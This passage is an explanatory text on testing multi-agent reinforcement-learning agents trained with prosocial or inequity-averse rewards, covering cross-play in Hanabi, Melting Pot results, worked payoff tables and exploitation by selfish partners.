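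The test comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The two players share a score of up to 25. Agents trained by a leading method of the time scored 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner treated it as "play your second". The agents already shared a score, so giving more weight to the partner's score could not have helped.

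The remedy, other-play, shuffles the colours separately for each agent during training, so that a convention cannot depend on a particular colour. For example, two agents trained separately might have to choose the same one of ten levers, nine of which give a reward of 1 and the tenth 0.9. Agents that train together normally settle on one of the nine, so two from separate training runs match only one time in nine. Other-play agents choose the tenth, because it is the only lever they can tell apart from the rest. In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

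Hanabi has no conflict of interest, so a fall in cross-play scores is easy to interpret. In a social dilemma, the fall may have a cause other than incompatible conventions. Suppose that one run of Game A at a weight of 0.25 ended in cooperation and another in defection. With their training partners, the pairs earn 10 and 6 points, an average of 8, but a mixed pair earns only 4, even though no arbitrary convention is involved. The designer should compare runs that score about the same with their training partners, and check whether the mismatch hurts both agents or helps one and hurts the other.

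A few badly trained agents can also distort the average. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) discarded versions of their method that performed poorly even with their own partners, but three of the eight runs in one remaining version were still noticeably weak. If every run plays every other, those three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings, so Wolski and colleagues used each run in only one pairing per version when estimating uncertainty.

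They mainly wanted to know whether separate runs of the same code are a fair substitute for agents programmed by different teams. They varied details that teams might choose differently, such as the network and the learning-rate schedule, and kept 11 of 22 versions. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, which is not a meaningful difference. This is reassuring, but it covers only one game and one method, other-play, which is supposed to avoid fragile conventions. The result may not hold for agents trained on an ordinary prosocial reward, which lack that protection.

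Even good cross-play scores are weak evidence that an agent will coordinate well with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board-game club play Hanabi with two agents. The agent trained without other-play scored 20.99 with agents from other training runs but only 9.15 with the club members. The agent trained with other-play scored 15.75 with the club members.

### Comparing incomes and roles

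The remaining test breaks the raw total down by agent and by role. A single measure of equality is a poor substitute for this breakdown. The 2021 Melting Pot paper (Leibo et al.) measures equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means that every agent earns the same. The paper counts negative rewards as zero. If six agents earn equal amounts and a seventh, who cleans full-time, earns nothing, the measure is 0.86, and it would be the same if the cleaner had lost 100 points.

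Incomes alone do not show whether any agent objects to an outcome. Agents may accept unequal incomes, or they may earn equal incomes because one of them blocked a better outcome that would have paid it less. The designer can start the agents at the most efficient outcome and see which one abandons it first, then swap their roles to help explain why. If whoever holds the low-paid role leaves, the pay is probably the problem. If the same agent leaves in every role, it may lack a skill or have a different preference from the others.

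Leibo and colleagues also run a test they call universalization, in which copies of one agent fill every place in a world. A group of agents with different specialities can do well where a group of copies of one specialist fails. This happened in one of their chemistry worlds, where agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE did well in other tests but poorly as copies. The result shows that the agents depended on fixed roles, but it does not show whether they disagreed over those roles.

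### Three groups with the same score

An invented example shows how the tests fit together. Three pairs of agents each earn 6 of a possible 10 points a round, split equally. The first two pairs play Game A, with weights of 0.1 and 0.25. The third pair has to agree on a project. Project X gives 8 points to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, project Y gives 3 to each, and both agents get nothing if they choose different projects. The agents in this pair are averse to inequity, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, and they have settled on Y.

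| Test | Pair 1: Game A, w = 0.1 | Pair 2: Game A, w = 0.25 | Pair 3: two projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw income | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Newcomer joins the pair as it is | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Newcomer joins at the best outcome | Defects, for 5.2 instead of 5 | Cooperates, for 5 instead of 4 | As agent 2, leaves X, for 0 instead of −1 |
| Restart from the best outcome | Total falls back to 6 | Total stays at 10 | Total falls back to 6 |
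| Raw income of the agent that leaves first | Rises from 5 to 6 | Nobody leaves | Falls from 2 to 0 |
| Diagnosis | Preference too weak | Wrong equilibrium | Division problem |

The pairs have identical scores, incomes and results in the first newcomer test. The restart distinguishes pair 2 from the others. Pairs 1 and 3 both abandon the best outcome, but the agent that leaves in pair 1 gains raw points at its partner's expense, while the one in pair 3 gives up some of its own points to escape an unequal deal. Making the agents more averse to being behind would make pair 3 worse. Transferring 3 points from agent 1 to agent 2 would give each of them 5 and remove agent 2's reason to leave.

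A group can have several problems at once. If the designer raises pair 1's weight to 0.25, the agents still defect out of habit, which puts them in the same position as pair 2. Their score stays the same even though the higher weight removed the first of two obstacles, so it makes sense to repeat the tests after each change.

### Meeting partners without the preference

A group can pass all these tests and still do badly with outsiders. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner defects no matter what the shaped agent does, so how the shaped agent responds to defection determines how much it loses.

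In Game A at a weight of 1/2, the shaped agent's best reply to defection is still to defect, so it earns 3 raw points and is not exploited. In Game B at a weight of 0.3, its best reply to defection is to cooperate, so it earns 0 raw points while its partner earns 5.

A selfish partner can generally exploit an agent whose weight is above the fear threshold, but two shaped agents can sustain cooperation only if their weight reaches the greed threshold. Borderline cases aside, only weights that produce an assurance game both avoid this exploitation and allow sustained cooperation.

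| Game | Two shaped agents can sustain cooperation | A known defector can exploit the agent | Cooperative and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From 0.125 | Above 0.625 | 0.125 to 0.625 |
| B | From 0.4 | Above 0.2 | No weight |
| C | From 0.25 | Above 0.25 | Only 0.25, where the agent is indifferent |

Anyone training agents for Games B or C who expects selfish partners should therefore not rely on a fixed weight. Inequity aversion is safer because it never makes cooperating with a known defector worthwhile in these games.

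A preference that is safe against a known defector can still greatly reduce an agent's raw score when the agent cannot tell cooperators from defectors. Suppose such an agent in Game A has a weight of 1/2, and that 30% of its partners cooperate while the rest always defect. Cooperating gives it an average shaped reward of 2.9 and defecting gives it 2.7, so it cooperates with everyone. It then earns 0.1 raw points on average, when defecting would have earned it 3.9.

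What an agent has learned to do can also differ from what it prefers. If everyone cooperated in training, the agent may never have practised defecting against a defector, even though its shaped reward favours that. The designer can check by training it for a while with a frozen defector. If the agent learns to protect itself, it only lacked experience, and training with a wider range of partners should help. If it keeps cooperating, its weight may be above the fear threshold, in which case more practice will not help.

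### What tests with unfamiliar partners have found

The Melting Pot suite tests trained agents with new partners in environments the agents already know. The agents outnumber the new partners in "resident" scenarios and are outnumbered by them in "visitor" scenarios. The main score is the average raw reward of the agents under test, so it does not count benefits to their partners.

Leibo and colleagues compared selfish agents with prosocial ones that maximised the group's average reward. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In a stag hunt and a Battle of the Sexes game, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms did about as well in training as selfish ones, but scored closer to random with strangers. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the prosocial agents learning only to cooperate during training, which let defectors exploit them. The exception was Clean Up, where only prosocial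 agents learned to do significantly better than random.

Agapiou and colleagues found better results for prosocial agents, although these agents still trailed overall. They had the best scores in several worlds, including Clean Up, two versions of Commons Harvest, and games based on the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Both sets of results call for caution because the stag hunt result changed between them. Agapiou and colleagues had added scenarios and altered the learning algorithms, so the partners and the training method may matter as much as the preference.

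Neither study tested a moderate weight. Most worlds in the 2021 suite have around eight players, so maximising the group's average corresponds to a prosocial weight of about 7/8. At that weight, a low score can come from exploitation or from the idleness that team rewards encourage, and the main score does not distinguish the two causes.

The strangers' income helps identify which problem remains. In most of the worlds that Leibo and colleagues checked, strangers earned more with prosocial partners than with selfish ones. If the prosocial agents also earn less, exploitation is a reasonable explanation. In the cooking and chemistry worlds, the strangers did not benefit, because the prosocial agents had never learned the task. In a version of chicken, the strangers earned far more, but their incomes became slightly less equal, probably because not every stranger found a prosocial agent to exploit.

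An agent can also score well with strangers without cooperating. The 2023 *Melting Pot Contest* invited researchers to submit agents that could cooperate with new partners. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the entries using labels for the social skills that each of the 51 test scenarios required. The highest-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that required none of these skills, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winner used hand-written rules for each world.

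The estimates for individual skills are rough because some skills appeared in only a few scenarios. Tešić and colleagues also kept only the skills whose presence was associated with lower scores among the stronger entries, which may exaggerate how much those entries depended on easy scenarios. Still, a designer who uses such a suite should report scores on the scenarios that require cooperation separately.

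*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* extends this kind of testing to language-model agents, which interact in simulations written in ordinary language. It measures how well an agent finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain with a variety of partners. A selfish agent could also score well, so a designer who wants to know whether shaping caused a good score needs to compare it with the score of the same model without shaping.
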